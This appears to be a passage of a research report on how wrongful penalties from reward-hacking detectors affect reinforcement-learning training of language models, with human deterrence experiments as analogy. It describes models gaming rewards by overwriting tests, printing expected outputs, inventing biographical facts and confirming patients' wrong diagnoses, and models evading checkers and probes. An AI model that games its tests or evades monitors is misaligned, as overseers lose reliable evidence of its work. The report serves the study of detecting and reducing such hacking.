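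Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, showed that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than failing to punish the guilty whenever people dislike risk. They also expected this because people may feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and may lose respect for a rule that punishes them for following it.

An experiment in Milan tested these ideas on 192 students. Each student decided whether to take €10 from another student. Thieves kept the money but might be fined €10, and honest students might be fined the same amount by mistake. The students knew how likely a thief was to escape the fine and how likely an honest student was to be fined.

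In the first experiment, 48 students made this choice several times under different error rates, starting with €10 in the four conditions below:

- When every thief and no honest player paid the fine, 29.2% stole, although stealing earned them nothing.
- When half the thieves escaped, 81.3% stole.
- When half the honest players paid a fine by mistake, 86.5% stole.
- When a quarter of the thieves escaped and a quarter of the honest players paid, 77.1% stole.

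In the last three conditions, *J* was 0.5 and stealing was worth €5 on average. The inequality predicts that all three would deter equally well, and they nearly did. The gap between 81.3% and 86.5% is small enough to be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 144 other students each made a single choice. The gap was larger, with 75.0% stealing when half the thieves escaped and 91.7% when half the honest players paid a wrongful fine. Rizzolli and Stanca then varied the starting money to find out why. A thief who starts with €0 and might escape the fine ends up with €0 or €10, the same outcomes as an honest player who starts with €10 and risks a wrongful fine. An honest player who starts with €20 and risks a wrongful fine ends up with €10 or €20.

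| Error | Possible results €10 or €20 | Possible results €0 or €10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the thieves escape | 75.0% stole | 94.4% stole |
| Half the honest players pay a fine | 77.8% stole | 91.7% stole |

When the amounts at stake were the same, the kind of error made no significant difference. Players stole more when not stealing might leave them with nothing. Rizzolli and Stanca conclude that ordinary dislike of risk explains the whole gap, and they found no sign of a special aversion to wrongful punishment. Each percentage is based on 36 students, so the difference between 75.0% and 91.7% is six people.

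A training algorithm isn't risk-averse in the way people are. A 10% chance of losing 3.0 lowers the average reward by 0.3, however much the model would otherwise earn. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which changes the size of the updates, but it doesn't treat a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size. Png's equal-harm result should therefore fit a model in training better than people. A developer arguing that wrongful penalties are the worse error needs a reason other than risk aversion, such as lost skill.

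A model might still act cautiously if its instructions mention a penalty, because it learned from text written by people who fear punishment. This caution would be a reaction to the prompt, and it could occur even if no penalty ever followed.

### Cooperation under mistaken punishment

Groups have a similar problem to a developer with an unreliable detector. Everyone gains if all members contribute, but each member gains more by contributing nothing. *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) studied this with 390 economics students in Copenhagen. Each member of a group of five received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a shared fund. Every point in the fund gave each member 0.3 points, so the group received 1.5 points in total, but the contributor had a net loss of 0.7.

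The software fined players either 0.6 or 0.8 points for every point they kept. With the higher fine, keeping a point earned less than contributing it. Students who faced the higher fine contributed 24% of their points before it was introduced and 86% once it was in place. The lower fine roughly doubled contributions, even though it was too small to make contributing profitable.

Markussen and colleagues then added errors at a rate of 25% or 50%. In one version, some players paid the maximum fine however much they contributed. In the other, some players paid no fine however little they contributed. If *p* is the error rate and *F* is the fine per point, contributing one more point changes a player's average earnings by

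0.3 + (1 − *p*)*F* − 1

This holds for both kinds of error, as Png's result predicts. With the higher fine, the value falls from +0.1 without errors to −0.1 at a 25% error rate, so even the smaller error rate makes selfishness profitable again.

Contributions fell by 23% to 42%. The drop was about the same for both kinds of error, except with the higher fine and a 50% error rate, where wrongful fines lowered contributions by 1.7 points more. In nearly every version, the students earned less with error-prone fines than in the first round, which had no fines.

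The students saw wrongful fines as less fair than missed ones. When asked how others would judge the two errors, 58% said a wrongful fine was unfair or very unfair, compared with 45% for a missed one. But when groups could pay to replace wrongful fines with missed ones, they did not offer clearly more than the change was worth in money. With the higher fine and 25% errors, the change was worth 4 points on average and they offered 4.6, a difference that could be chance. With 50% errors, it was worth 8 points and they offered only 5.5.

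*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) describes an experiment in Bonn in which players punished each other. They played ten rounds in groups of four, and after each round every player saw a report of what the others had contributed. Depending on the group, the reports were right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and a wrong report showed a random number. Players could then pay one unit to take three from another player.

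Players punished more often as their information became less reliable, though more mildly each time, so selfish players had little reason to change and many generous ones lost money. Punishment no longer kept cooperation high. With 10% errors, the groups were about as well off as groups that couldn't punish at all, and with 50% errors they were worse off.

Markussen and colleagues describe an earlier game, by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, in which one player decided whom to punish. That player punished less often when errors fell on honest players, and cooperation then declined faster than it did when errors let selfish players escape punishment.

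The games support the prediction that both errors weaken deterrence by similar amounts. The findings about earnings are harder to apply to AI, because a model has no use for its reward points after training. The developer loses whatever the model would have learned from the penalised honest solutions. The behaviour of human punishers is also a poor guide, because an automated detector doesn't become hesitant or vengeful when it makes mistakes.

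Human reactions to the severity of punishment may not carry over to models either. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe used a laboratory game about taking money and found that potential offenders responded strongly to the expected chance of punishment but not to its size. For a model, the size of the penalty enters the reward directly, so a heavier penalty (higher *w*) can make up for a poor detector (low *J*), up to the point where giving up brings the most reward.

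### Deterrence without foresight

The students in Milan and Copenhagen knew the error rates before they chose, but a model in training usually gets information about the penalty only from its own attempts. The inequality still shows which behaviour earns more reward, but a penalty can't deter the model from hacking until the model has received it.

This matters most early in training, when hacks are so rare that nearly all penalties are wrongful. Wong and colleagues used 256 attempts in each training step. At the untrained model's hacking rate of 0.09%, only about one step in five contains at least one attempted hack. Until hacks become more common, the model learns little from the detector except which kinds of honest work to avoid.

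## What wrongful penalties do to learning

After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A wrongful penalty adjusts them to make the model less likely to repeat whatever it did in the flagged attempt.

### One wrongful penalty, step by step

Suppose the model makes eight honest attempts at a LeetCode puzzle. Three solve it and earn 3.5 each, and five compile but fail and earn 0.5 each. The average is 1.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.45, so GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of +1.29 and each failure an advantage of −0.77.

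Now the detector wrongly flags one of the three correct solutions, and that solution's reward drops to 0.5. The average reward falls to 1.25 and the standard deviation to about 1.30. The other two correct solutions have an advantage of +1.73, while the flagged one has −0.58, the same as the five failures.

For each attempt, the algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would raise that attempt's probability fastest. It multiplies each of these directions by the attempt's advantage, averages the eight results and takes a small step:

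change in parameters = η × average of (advantage × direction)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Because the flagged solution's advantage is negative, the update moves opposite to that solution's direction, making the model less likely to write it again.

The effect depends on how many of the other attempts succeed. The table shows the advantage of one correct solution with and without a wrongful flag.

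| Correct solutions among the eight | Advantage without the flag | Advantage with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 |

In the first row, the detector flags the only correct solution. All eight attempts then have the same reward, so the group produces no update and the model learns nothing from solving a hard puzzle. In the last row, every attempt succeeds, so the group would leave the model unchanged if there were no flag. The flag instead pushes the model strongly away from a correct solution. As a model improves, the harm from wrongful penalties therefore shifts from wasting rare successes to discouraging work the model already does well.

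Subtracting a fixed penalty can also punish one honest failure more than the others. If the detector instead flags one of the five failing programs, the standard LeetCode penalty lowers that program's reward to −2.5. Its advantage is then −1.89, compared with −0.38 for the other four failures, so the update discourages it about five times as strongly, even though it may have come closest to working.

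### Misplaced blame

The penalty applies to the whole attempt. Suppose the flagged solution contains a table of precomputed prime numbers, a check for empty input and a sensible way of splitting the problem into steps. Only the table looked suspicious, but the update makes all three less likely.

Much of this misplaced blame cancels out. If the other two correct solutions also check for empty input, their advantages of +1.73 outweigh the −0.58. A habit is most at risk when it appears mainly alongside whatever the detector flags. If the model usually estimates a program's running time just before it builds a table, penalties for tables will also discourage the estimates.

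*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn much more from a single score than the feature that triggered it. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract long decimals, using a checker they had deliberately broken so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, rather than simply inserting the word. Qwen3-1.7B ended up getting 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker.

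That was a mistaken reward, but GRPO spreads a mistaken penalty over an attempt in the same way. Repeated penalties for one suspicious line could discourage the whole way of working that tends to produce it.

### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how scoring errors affect GRPO over a whole training run. Their error terms refer to rewards, not to a hack detector's flags, so their "false positive" is a wrong solution that earns a reward.

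| Term in *Rate or Fate?* | Meaning | Nearest equivalent for a hack detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A wrong solution earns a reward | Missed hack, at a rate of 1 − *t* |
| False negative | A correct solution earns nothing | Wrongful penalty, at a rate of *f* |

Their *J* is the share of correct solutions that earn a reward minus the share of wrong ones that do. In this report's terms, that is (1 − *f*) − (1 − *t*) = *t* − *f*, so the two definitions of *J* are equivalent.

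In the simplest version of the model, each attempt at a task is either good or bad. If *p* is the share of bad ones, it changes over time at the rate

d*p*/d*time* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A good solution earns *J* more than a bad one on average, and GRPO divides that difference by σ. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) appears because the algorithm learns from contrasts, so a group needs both kinds of solution. The other appears because a given change in the parameters barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. With a perfect scorer, *p* falls about 127 times faster when half the solutions are bad than when 1% are.

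Only *J* can change the sign, which gives three regimes:

- If *J* is above zero, bad solutions become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If *J* is zero, training has no consistent direction.
- If *J* is below zero, bad solutions take over.

In the first case, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate", errors slow the model's learning but don't change what it ends up learning. At a *J* of 0.5, for example, training should take roughly twice as many steps.

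They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with attempts in groups of eight and rewards reversed at random. They ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| *J* | Wrong solutions that earned a reward | Correct solutions that earned nothing | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
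| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but the claim about the endpoint is less certain because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still well behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have ended with more training.

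The two runs at *J* = 0.3 also suggest that rejecting correct solutions does less harm than rewarding wrong ones. The paper presents this as support for the theory, but the theory predicts the opposite late in training. Ten times as much training should leave about a hundredth of the bad solutions if the scorer never rejects a correct one, but a tenth if it sometimes does. The runs were probably too short to test that prediction.

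Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more computation can make up for the errors. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and varied both error rates from 0% to 50%. Increasing the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 improved accuracy but didn't close the gap. In another test, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per question and 30% of rewards reversed than with four attempts and no errors, so extra computation can offset some of the errors.

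The paper concludes that rejecting correct answers does more harm than rewarding wrong ones, the reverse of what happened at *J* = 0.3. The evidence is weak, because each setting had a single run and the formula fitted to the larger model's final results gives the two errors nearly equal effects. In the smaller model's formula, a 50% rate of wrongful rewards does more harm than a 50% rate of wrongful rejections.

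Part of the disagreement about endpoints comes from the KL penalty, a common addition to GRPO that pulls the model back towards its starting point. Rad and colleagues left it out. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proved that with the KL penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, because the reward's pull weakens as *J* falls while the penalty's pull stays the same. So "rate, not fate" holds only without it.

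### Why a positive *J* may not be enough

The model with only good and bad solutions leaves out something important about hacking, which is that honest attempts often fail. Suppose a detector sets the reward of every flagged attempt to zero, as Reflection's judge did with Beam's correctness score. An unflagged attempt earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A hack that always passes keeps its reward with probability 1 − *t*. An honest attempt has to pass the tests and also escape a wrongful flag, which happens with probability *s*(1 − *f*). Honest work becomes more common relative to hacking when

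*s*(1 − *f*) > 1 − *t*

The deterrence inequality gives the same condition for a standard penalty on passing attempts only.

At a solve rate of 35%, with a detector that has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, honest work receives an average reward of 0.315 and hacking receives 0.1, so honest work grows. With *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, honest work receives 0.245 and hacking receives 0.3, so hacking grows even though *J* is 0.4, well inside the range where the simpler model predicts success. The condition reduces to *J* > 0 only if every honest attempt passes.

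With the weaker detector, hacking earns more than honest work only because of the wrongful penalties. If the detector still missed 30% of hacks but never flagged honest work, honest attempts would earn 0.35, more than hacks would.

The outcome isn't quite settled at that point. An honest solution that passes still earns 0.7 on average, more than a hack, so training continues to reinforce correct solutions and the solve rate may rise. If it rises above 43% before hacking takes over, honest attempts will earn more on average than hacks. But each hack replaces an honest attempt that the model could have learned from.

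### Random and systematic errors

So far we have assumed that the detector is equally likely to flag any honest solution. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it doesn't depend on the task or on what the model wrote, once we know whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it does. A judge that mistakes lookup tables for copied answers makes a systematic error.

Random checker errors mostly had mild effects in an arithmetic experiment. When the checker rejected half of all correct answers at random, Qwen3-1.7B still reached 84.1%, close to the 85.6% it reached with an accurate checker. OLMo3-7B lost more, reaching 80.0% instead of 93.5% in the same number of steps.

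Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye defend a similar view in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on basic Python problems and found average losses of about two percentage points or less with error rates up to 30%. But those errors reversed the results of whole groups of attempts. Reversing a whole group changes only the sign of each advantage, so the updates from correct groups outweigh those from reversed ones. Wrongful penalties affect individual attempts. When Plesner and colleagues applied a 10% error rate to individual attempts, Qwen3-8B scored 0.863 on their test, compared with 0.883 when the errors affected whole groups and 0.884 without errors. GLM4-9B scored 0.835 with errors in individual attempts and 0.895 with errors in whole groups. The figures for individual attempts come from only two runs for Qwen3-8B and one for GLM4-9B.

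If a detector repeatedly flags the same honest method by mistake, the model can stop using it. GRPO reinforces a method when its average reward is higher than the group's. Suppose attempts at a puzzle earn 0.35 on average, programs with lookup tables pass half the time, and flagged programs get zero reward. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of the lookup-table programs, they earn 0.45 on average and become more common. If it flags 40%, they earn 0.30 and become rarer, although they solve more puzzles than the average attempt. The group's average also rises as the model improves. Once it reaches 0.8, even a method that always works will become rarer if the detector flags it 30% of the time, because it earns only 0.7.

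Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected correct answers if they contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The models stopped using this harmless marker and ended up almost as accurate as before, at 85.2% for Qwen and 93.0% for OLMo. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that kept the software from identifying the language correctly.

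These models lost little accuracy because they had other ways to give a correct answer. If a detector flags every honest solution to a certain kind of task, such as repairing a test suite, the model has no other honest solution to switch to. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects everything in one domain, the model has nothing to learn from in that domain.

Consistently missing a hack tends to be worse than consistently penalising honest behaviour, as the "python" experiment showed. A wrongful penalty teaches the model to avoid the penalised behaviour, whereas a hack that the detector always misses earns more reward every time the model repeats it.

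### Why a lost method may not come back

Even if the developer later repairs the detector, the model won't necessarily recover the method. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) explains that all the data in this kind of training come from the model's own attempts. A method the model no longer tries can't earn a reward. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically, because GRPO multiplies existing probabilities and can't increase one that has reached zero.

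A language model rarely assigns a method a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. If the model uses a method in 1% of attempts, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will contain an example. At 0.01%, about one in 1,250 will. The developer can still restore the method by training on worked examples or returning to an earlier version of the model.

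GRPO also tends to concentrate on one correct method even without errors. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, if 60% of correct solutions use one method and 40% use another, the first gradually displaces the second, although both earn the same reward. Random wrongful penalties affect both methods equally and don't change this outcome, but systematic ones can cause the method that the detector flags less often to displace the other. Further training then makes that result hard to reverse.

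### The case against robustness

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the idea that this kind of training tolerates errors well. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy had still improved a great deal. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised the same answer in a different form. Using GPT-5 models and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose answers really were wrong.

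A model trained on this cleaned set of wrong answers scored 9 percentage points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Even when 10% of the answers were wrong, scores fell by 1.5 points on average. When the models could try each problem several times, the one trained on wrong answers solved up to 6.1% fewer than the untrained model.

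The second test used mistakes that were already in the data. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model has to translate into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

A wrong reference answer is a systematic error that rejects the correct solution and rewards one particular wrong answer every time the problem comes up. The wrong answers in the first test came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them, and it received 149% more reward on them than on correct data. A wrongful penalty withholds a reward without rewarding a wrong answer, so these losses probably overstate the damage that wrongful penalties alone would do.

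*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once random errors are separated from systematic ones. Models still differ in how well they tolerate random errors. In one of the reviewed studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 despite reversed rewards on 40% of questions, four points below its result without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%. The review also cites evidence that real checkers' mistakes cluster within groups of attempts at the same question, though differences in difficulty may explain some of the clustering.

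### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows a detector's error rates, a formula can remove their effect on the average reward. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted one from research on mislabelled data. For attempts that pass the tests, it becomes

corrected reward = (*r* − (1 − *t*)) / (*t* − *f*)

where *r* is 0 for a flagged attempt and 1 for an unflagged one. With the weaker detector, *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, an unflagged attempt earns 1.75 and a flagged one −0.75. A correct honest solution then earns exactly 1 on average and a hack earns 0. If failures keep their reward of 0, honest work earns more than hacking at any solve rate above zero.

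The correction works only on average. A wrongly flagged solution still earns −0.75, less than an honest failure. As *J* gets closer to zero, the corrected rewards grow larger and the updates more erratic. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel a correction that shifts and stretches all the rewards in a group equally. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either drop the division or use an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

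The study estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training data, for which it had correct answers, and deliberately made half of those answers wrong. One of the scoring models rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. With that model, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. Gains in programming were at most 1.5 points.

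Another correction, by Cai and colleagues, needs only the rate at which the scorer rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai's team estimated this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers, and that the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real scorers. But when Zhu and Kang tried it on their wrong reference answers, it didn't help, even though they supplied the true error rates.

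The correction failed because such methods assume that a scorer is equally likely to misjudge any correct answer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions overall, but flags 60% of honest solutions that use lookup tables and 1% of the rest. After the correction, an honest solution earns about 0.35 on average if it uses a lookup table and about 1.05 if it doesn't. The average across all honest solutions is right, but training still discourages lookup tables. The developer could estimate a separate error rate for each kind of honest solution, but one who knows which kind the detector keeps misjudging can usually fix the detector instead.

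## What training experiments have measured

Reward formulas predict how penalties for honest behaviour will change what a model does, but not how much of its ability to solve tasks honestly it will lose over a whole training run. Three research groups have trained small models on tasks with a known loophole and penalised them for using it. They measured how often the models hacked and how many tasks they still solved honestly.

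### Penalties against screening

Wong and colleagues ran the LeetCode experiment twice. In the first version, from December 2025, they trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, with three runs per setting. They compared penalties with screening, which drops flagged attempts from the update instead of lowering their reward.

In the earlier group of eight honest attempts, the detector wrongly flagged one of three correct solutions. With a penalty, the flagged solution gets an advantage of −0.58, so the update discourages it. With screening, the algorithm compares only the other seven attempts, and the two remaining correct solutions get an advantage of +1.58 while the five failures get −0.63. The flagged solution has no effect on the update, so the model misses one good example but doesn't learn to avoid it.

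Screening doesn't penalize hacks either, so a screened hack does nothing to discourage hacking. A hack that the detector misses still earns the full reward.

When the detector made no mistakes, hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties and reached only 0.9% with screening. Models trained with either method also solved more test puzzles than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the team.

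The team then simulated less accurate detectors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. At the same accuracy, penalties prevented more hacking than screening did, but they also reduced learning more. At 70% accuracy, such a detector flags 30% of honest attempts, and the team thought the model was probably starting to associate the penalties with harmless parts of its code.

Models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more puzzles than models trained with penalties, after adjustment for the detectors' accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 4.3 points, so the advantage could be very small. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

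Runs penalised by a real detector hacked less than runs penalised by a more accurate simulated one. The team trained a probe on examples of the loophole and used it to assign penalties. It classified only 80% of attempts correctly during training, yet none of the three runs learned to hack. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to hack, and the hacking rate averaged 15% across the three. The probe may have recognised early signs of hacking that the labels didn't count, in which case some of its apparent mistakes were useful. But with three runs each, the difference could easily be luck.

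Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was a much worse detector. During training it caught 85% to 95% of hacks but classified only about half of all attempts correctly, so most of its mistakes must have been honest attempts that it flagged as hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection against hacking. With screening, models hacked in two of three runs. With either method, models learned much less than with the probe.

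### Ten runs per setting

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used the same coding loophole and a medical task. Its best methods roughly matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The larger study that Wong and colleagues published in November 2026 had less encouraging results. It used ten runs per setting and 400 training steps. A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the model fell to solving less than half as many puzzles as before training.

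Standard penalties failed in most runs, whether the detector was the deception probe or Qwen3 235B as a judge. Models trained with the Qwen judge solved 12.7% of the test puzzles, barely more than the roughly 12% before training. Those trained with a larger judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4%, although the two judges had nearly the same catch and false-positive rates beforehand.

Screening was also less reliable than it had seemed. Even with perfect labels, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs. Programs that solved the puzzle and also overwrote the tests didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Overwriting the tests therefore became more common, even though screening removed every full hack.

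If the true failure rate is 40%, three runs in a row will all succeed about 22% of the time, so the good result from the first version isn't surprising. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, because four failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate from about 12% to 74%.

Detectors can lose accuracy when models train against them, as some did here and in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026). Partly for this reason, Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the detector is a probe.

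### Accepting more false positives

Wong and colleagues labelled the deception probe's three thresholds with false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, based on examples of deception from outside the coding task. On the LeetCode puzzles, the strictest threshold, labelled 10%, flagged about 40% of honest attempts, so a developer who trusted the label would have penalised four times as many honest attempts as intended.

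The most lenient threshold did not reduce hacking, and neither did penalties worth half the reward for passing. Stricter thresholds and heavier penalties worked better. To compare settings, the team divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Models tended to hack less when this ratio was higher (correlation −0.65).

The model had not yet started hacking in those 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties in this ratio fell on honest attempts. The settings that suppressed hacking best therefore also produced the most wrongful penalties early on. At a solve rate of 20%, the average reward before penalties is 1.1. At the strictest threshold, where the false-positive rate is 39.7%, wrongful penalties would subtract about 1.2 on average, which is more than the entire reward.

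Penalties on honest attempts probably don't themselves prevent hacking. A stricter threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-positive rate, and a heavier penalty lowers the reward for both caught hacks and wrongly flagged honest attempts. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of punishing hacks from the effect of punishing honest attempts.

Wong and colleagues advise developers to choose a high catch rate and accept a high false-positive rate. If a detector rarely intervenes, the model can learn that hacking earns reward, and once hacking spreads, the model may fail to learn much of what it otherwise would have. In one run at the strictest threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of attempts, all of them honest, and the model never started hacking. The model hacked in all ten runs on the same puzzles without a detector, so the probe probably prevented hacking.

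Few models gave up at that threshold, even though giving up earns more than honest work according to the earlier reward calculation. To learn to give up, a model first has to happen to write useless programs that the detector doesn't flag, and in most runs this apparently didn't happen often enough for the habit to spread. Collapse was common only with a sliding penalty that grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing, where 40% of runs collapsed. A sliding penalty lowers the reward for almost every attempt, so avoiding the detector can earn more than solving puzzles.

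### Easier tasks

Wong and colleagues got a clearer benefit from changing the training puzzles. Without a detector, models hacked in every run on the hardest of the three training sets, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Among models that hacked, those trained on the easiest set solved about four percentage points more of the test puzzles.

The team continued the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps to test whether slower learning explained this result, but hacking and performance barely changed. More plausibly, easier tasks give the model more honest successes to learn from, so a hack's reward exceeds the group's average by less. Giving partial credit for each test passed, which also rewards honest progress, made no clear difference.

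Making tasks easier also reduces hacking without penalising honest behaviour. But a developer who wants the model to learn difficult skills can't replace all the difficult tasks.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two tasks that didn't involve code. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered patients' questions from a medical website. An answer that agreed with the physician's earned 1.0. A wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggested diagnosis earned 0.5, and the model learned to confirm patients' mistakes.

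In the second task, the model wrote short biographies. The reward combined scores for accuracy, detail and writing quality but counted detail twice, and the model learned to invent facts.

The team used stricter thresholds and easier tasks. They either screened attempts with a probe or penalised them using a more capable judge. The table shows the results with probes.

| Task and setting | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Change in hacking |
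|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, original penalty | 18% | 10% | None |
| Medical, revised screening | 75% | 48% | −22.4 points |
| Biographies, original penalty | 62% | 27% | None |
| Biographies, revised screening | 68% | 32% | −9 points |

The revised medical probe flagged nearly half of all honest answers, yet the model performed only 1.2 percentage points worse than it did when trained without a detector. This is the best evidence that training can tolerate a high false-positive rate, but it applies to screening, where a false positive removes an example the model could have learned from. A penalty at the same threshold would have taught the model to avoid nearly half of its honest answers. The easier questions may also have hidden some of the harm from false positives.

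The biography probe did much worse in training than its catch rate suggests. It caught only about 30% of the hacked biographies that the model wrote as hacking became common. The easier tasks and screening also slightly weakened the probe's effect.

Judges worked better. On the medical task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, with no measured loss of performance. On the biographies, it reduced hacking by 86.2 points, almost eliminating it. But only 32% of the claims in those biographies were correct, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

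Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped reward hacking without affecting performance. This fits the coding and biography results well, though the medical judge was nearly an exception.

### A penalty that never falls on honest work

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty without false positives. The task is based on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the numbers and the file with the test, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test accept any answer.

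The team first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of them contained hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate to 96% in the final tests. As the model hacked more, it solved fewer puzzles honestly.

With penalties, the reward depended on the true answer as well as the test:

| Result | Reward |
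|---|---|
| The test passes and the answer is correct | 1 |
| The test passes but the answer is wrong | 1 − penalty |
| The test fails | 0 |

A correct answer could never lose reward. In the terms used for detectors, the catch rate was 100% and the false-positive rate was 0%.

Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. All three brought hacking below 20%, and heavier penalties worked better. Honest performance recovered and kept improving throughout training. Even under the heaviest penalty, a caught hack received a reward of 0.25. An honest failure received less, so hacking still increased the model's reward on puzzles it couldn't solve.

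Cheating also fell on other tasks as the penalty increased. On HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15%. On LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%.

Telling the model not to cheat harmed honest performance more than penalising cheating did. A mild instruction not to edit the test left honest performance near 40%, and a stricter one reduced it to zero. The best method was to remove the hacks from the worked examples before reinforcement learning began. The model then hardly ever hacked and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

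Khalifa and colleagues point out that a developer wouldn't need the true answers to penalise hacks in this game. A wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited a file, so a simple file comparison would catch every hack. But it would also flag a model that made a harmless edit and still solved the puzzle, much as *EvilGenie*'s file check flagged Gemini for tidying up. The developer would need to check the answer as well to guarantee that no honest solution is penalised.

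### When the cost appears late

Jiang and colleagues measured what happens when honest work is also penalised. They trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps on 200 programming contest problems and tested it on 60 others. The model couldn't edit the tests, but it could print the expected outputs, and its instructions allowed this. Passing the visible tests earned a reward of 1. The penalty was the detector's score, from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight.

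Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions cheated. Penalties based on the team's own probe, HackTrace, reduced that share to between 1% and 5% at weights of 2 or 10. Honest solutions that also passed hidden tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%. Most settings had 8 to 16 runs. The share of these honest solutions also rose for the larger Qwen3-14B, from 2.6% to 26.6%, though with only four runs without a penalty and six with one.

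HackTrace penalty weights of 1 or less did not reliably prevent cheating, because a caught hack could still earn more than an honest failure. At a weight of 0.5, 81% of passing solutions were still hacks.

The team also tested a self-report probe. The software asks the model whether it answered truthfully and fills in "Yes" as the reply, and the probe reads the model's activations at that point. With a weight of 10, this probe prevented cheating about as well as HackTrace over 120 steps, and the models passed about as many hidden tests.

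The self-report probe, however, penalised honest work much more than HackTrace did. In the second half of those 120 steps, honest solutions that passed the tests lost an average of 1.99 with the probe, twice their reward for passing, and 0.05 with HackTrace.

A conventional false-positive rate would have missed most of this penalty. Only 2.9% of honest passing solutions scored above 0.5 on the self-report probe. Even if all of those had received the maximum penalty of 10, they would account for only 0.29 of the 1.99 average. The rest came from small suspicion scores on solutions that a threshold of 0.5 would not have flagged.

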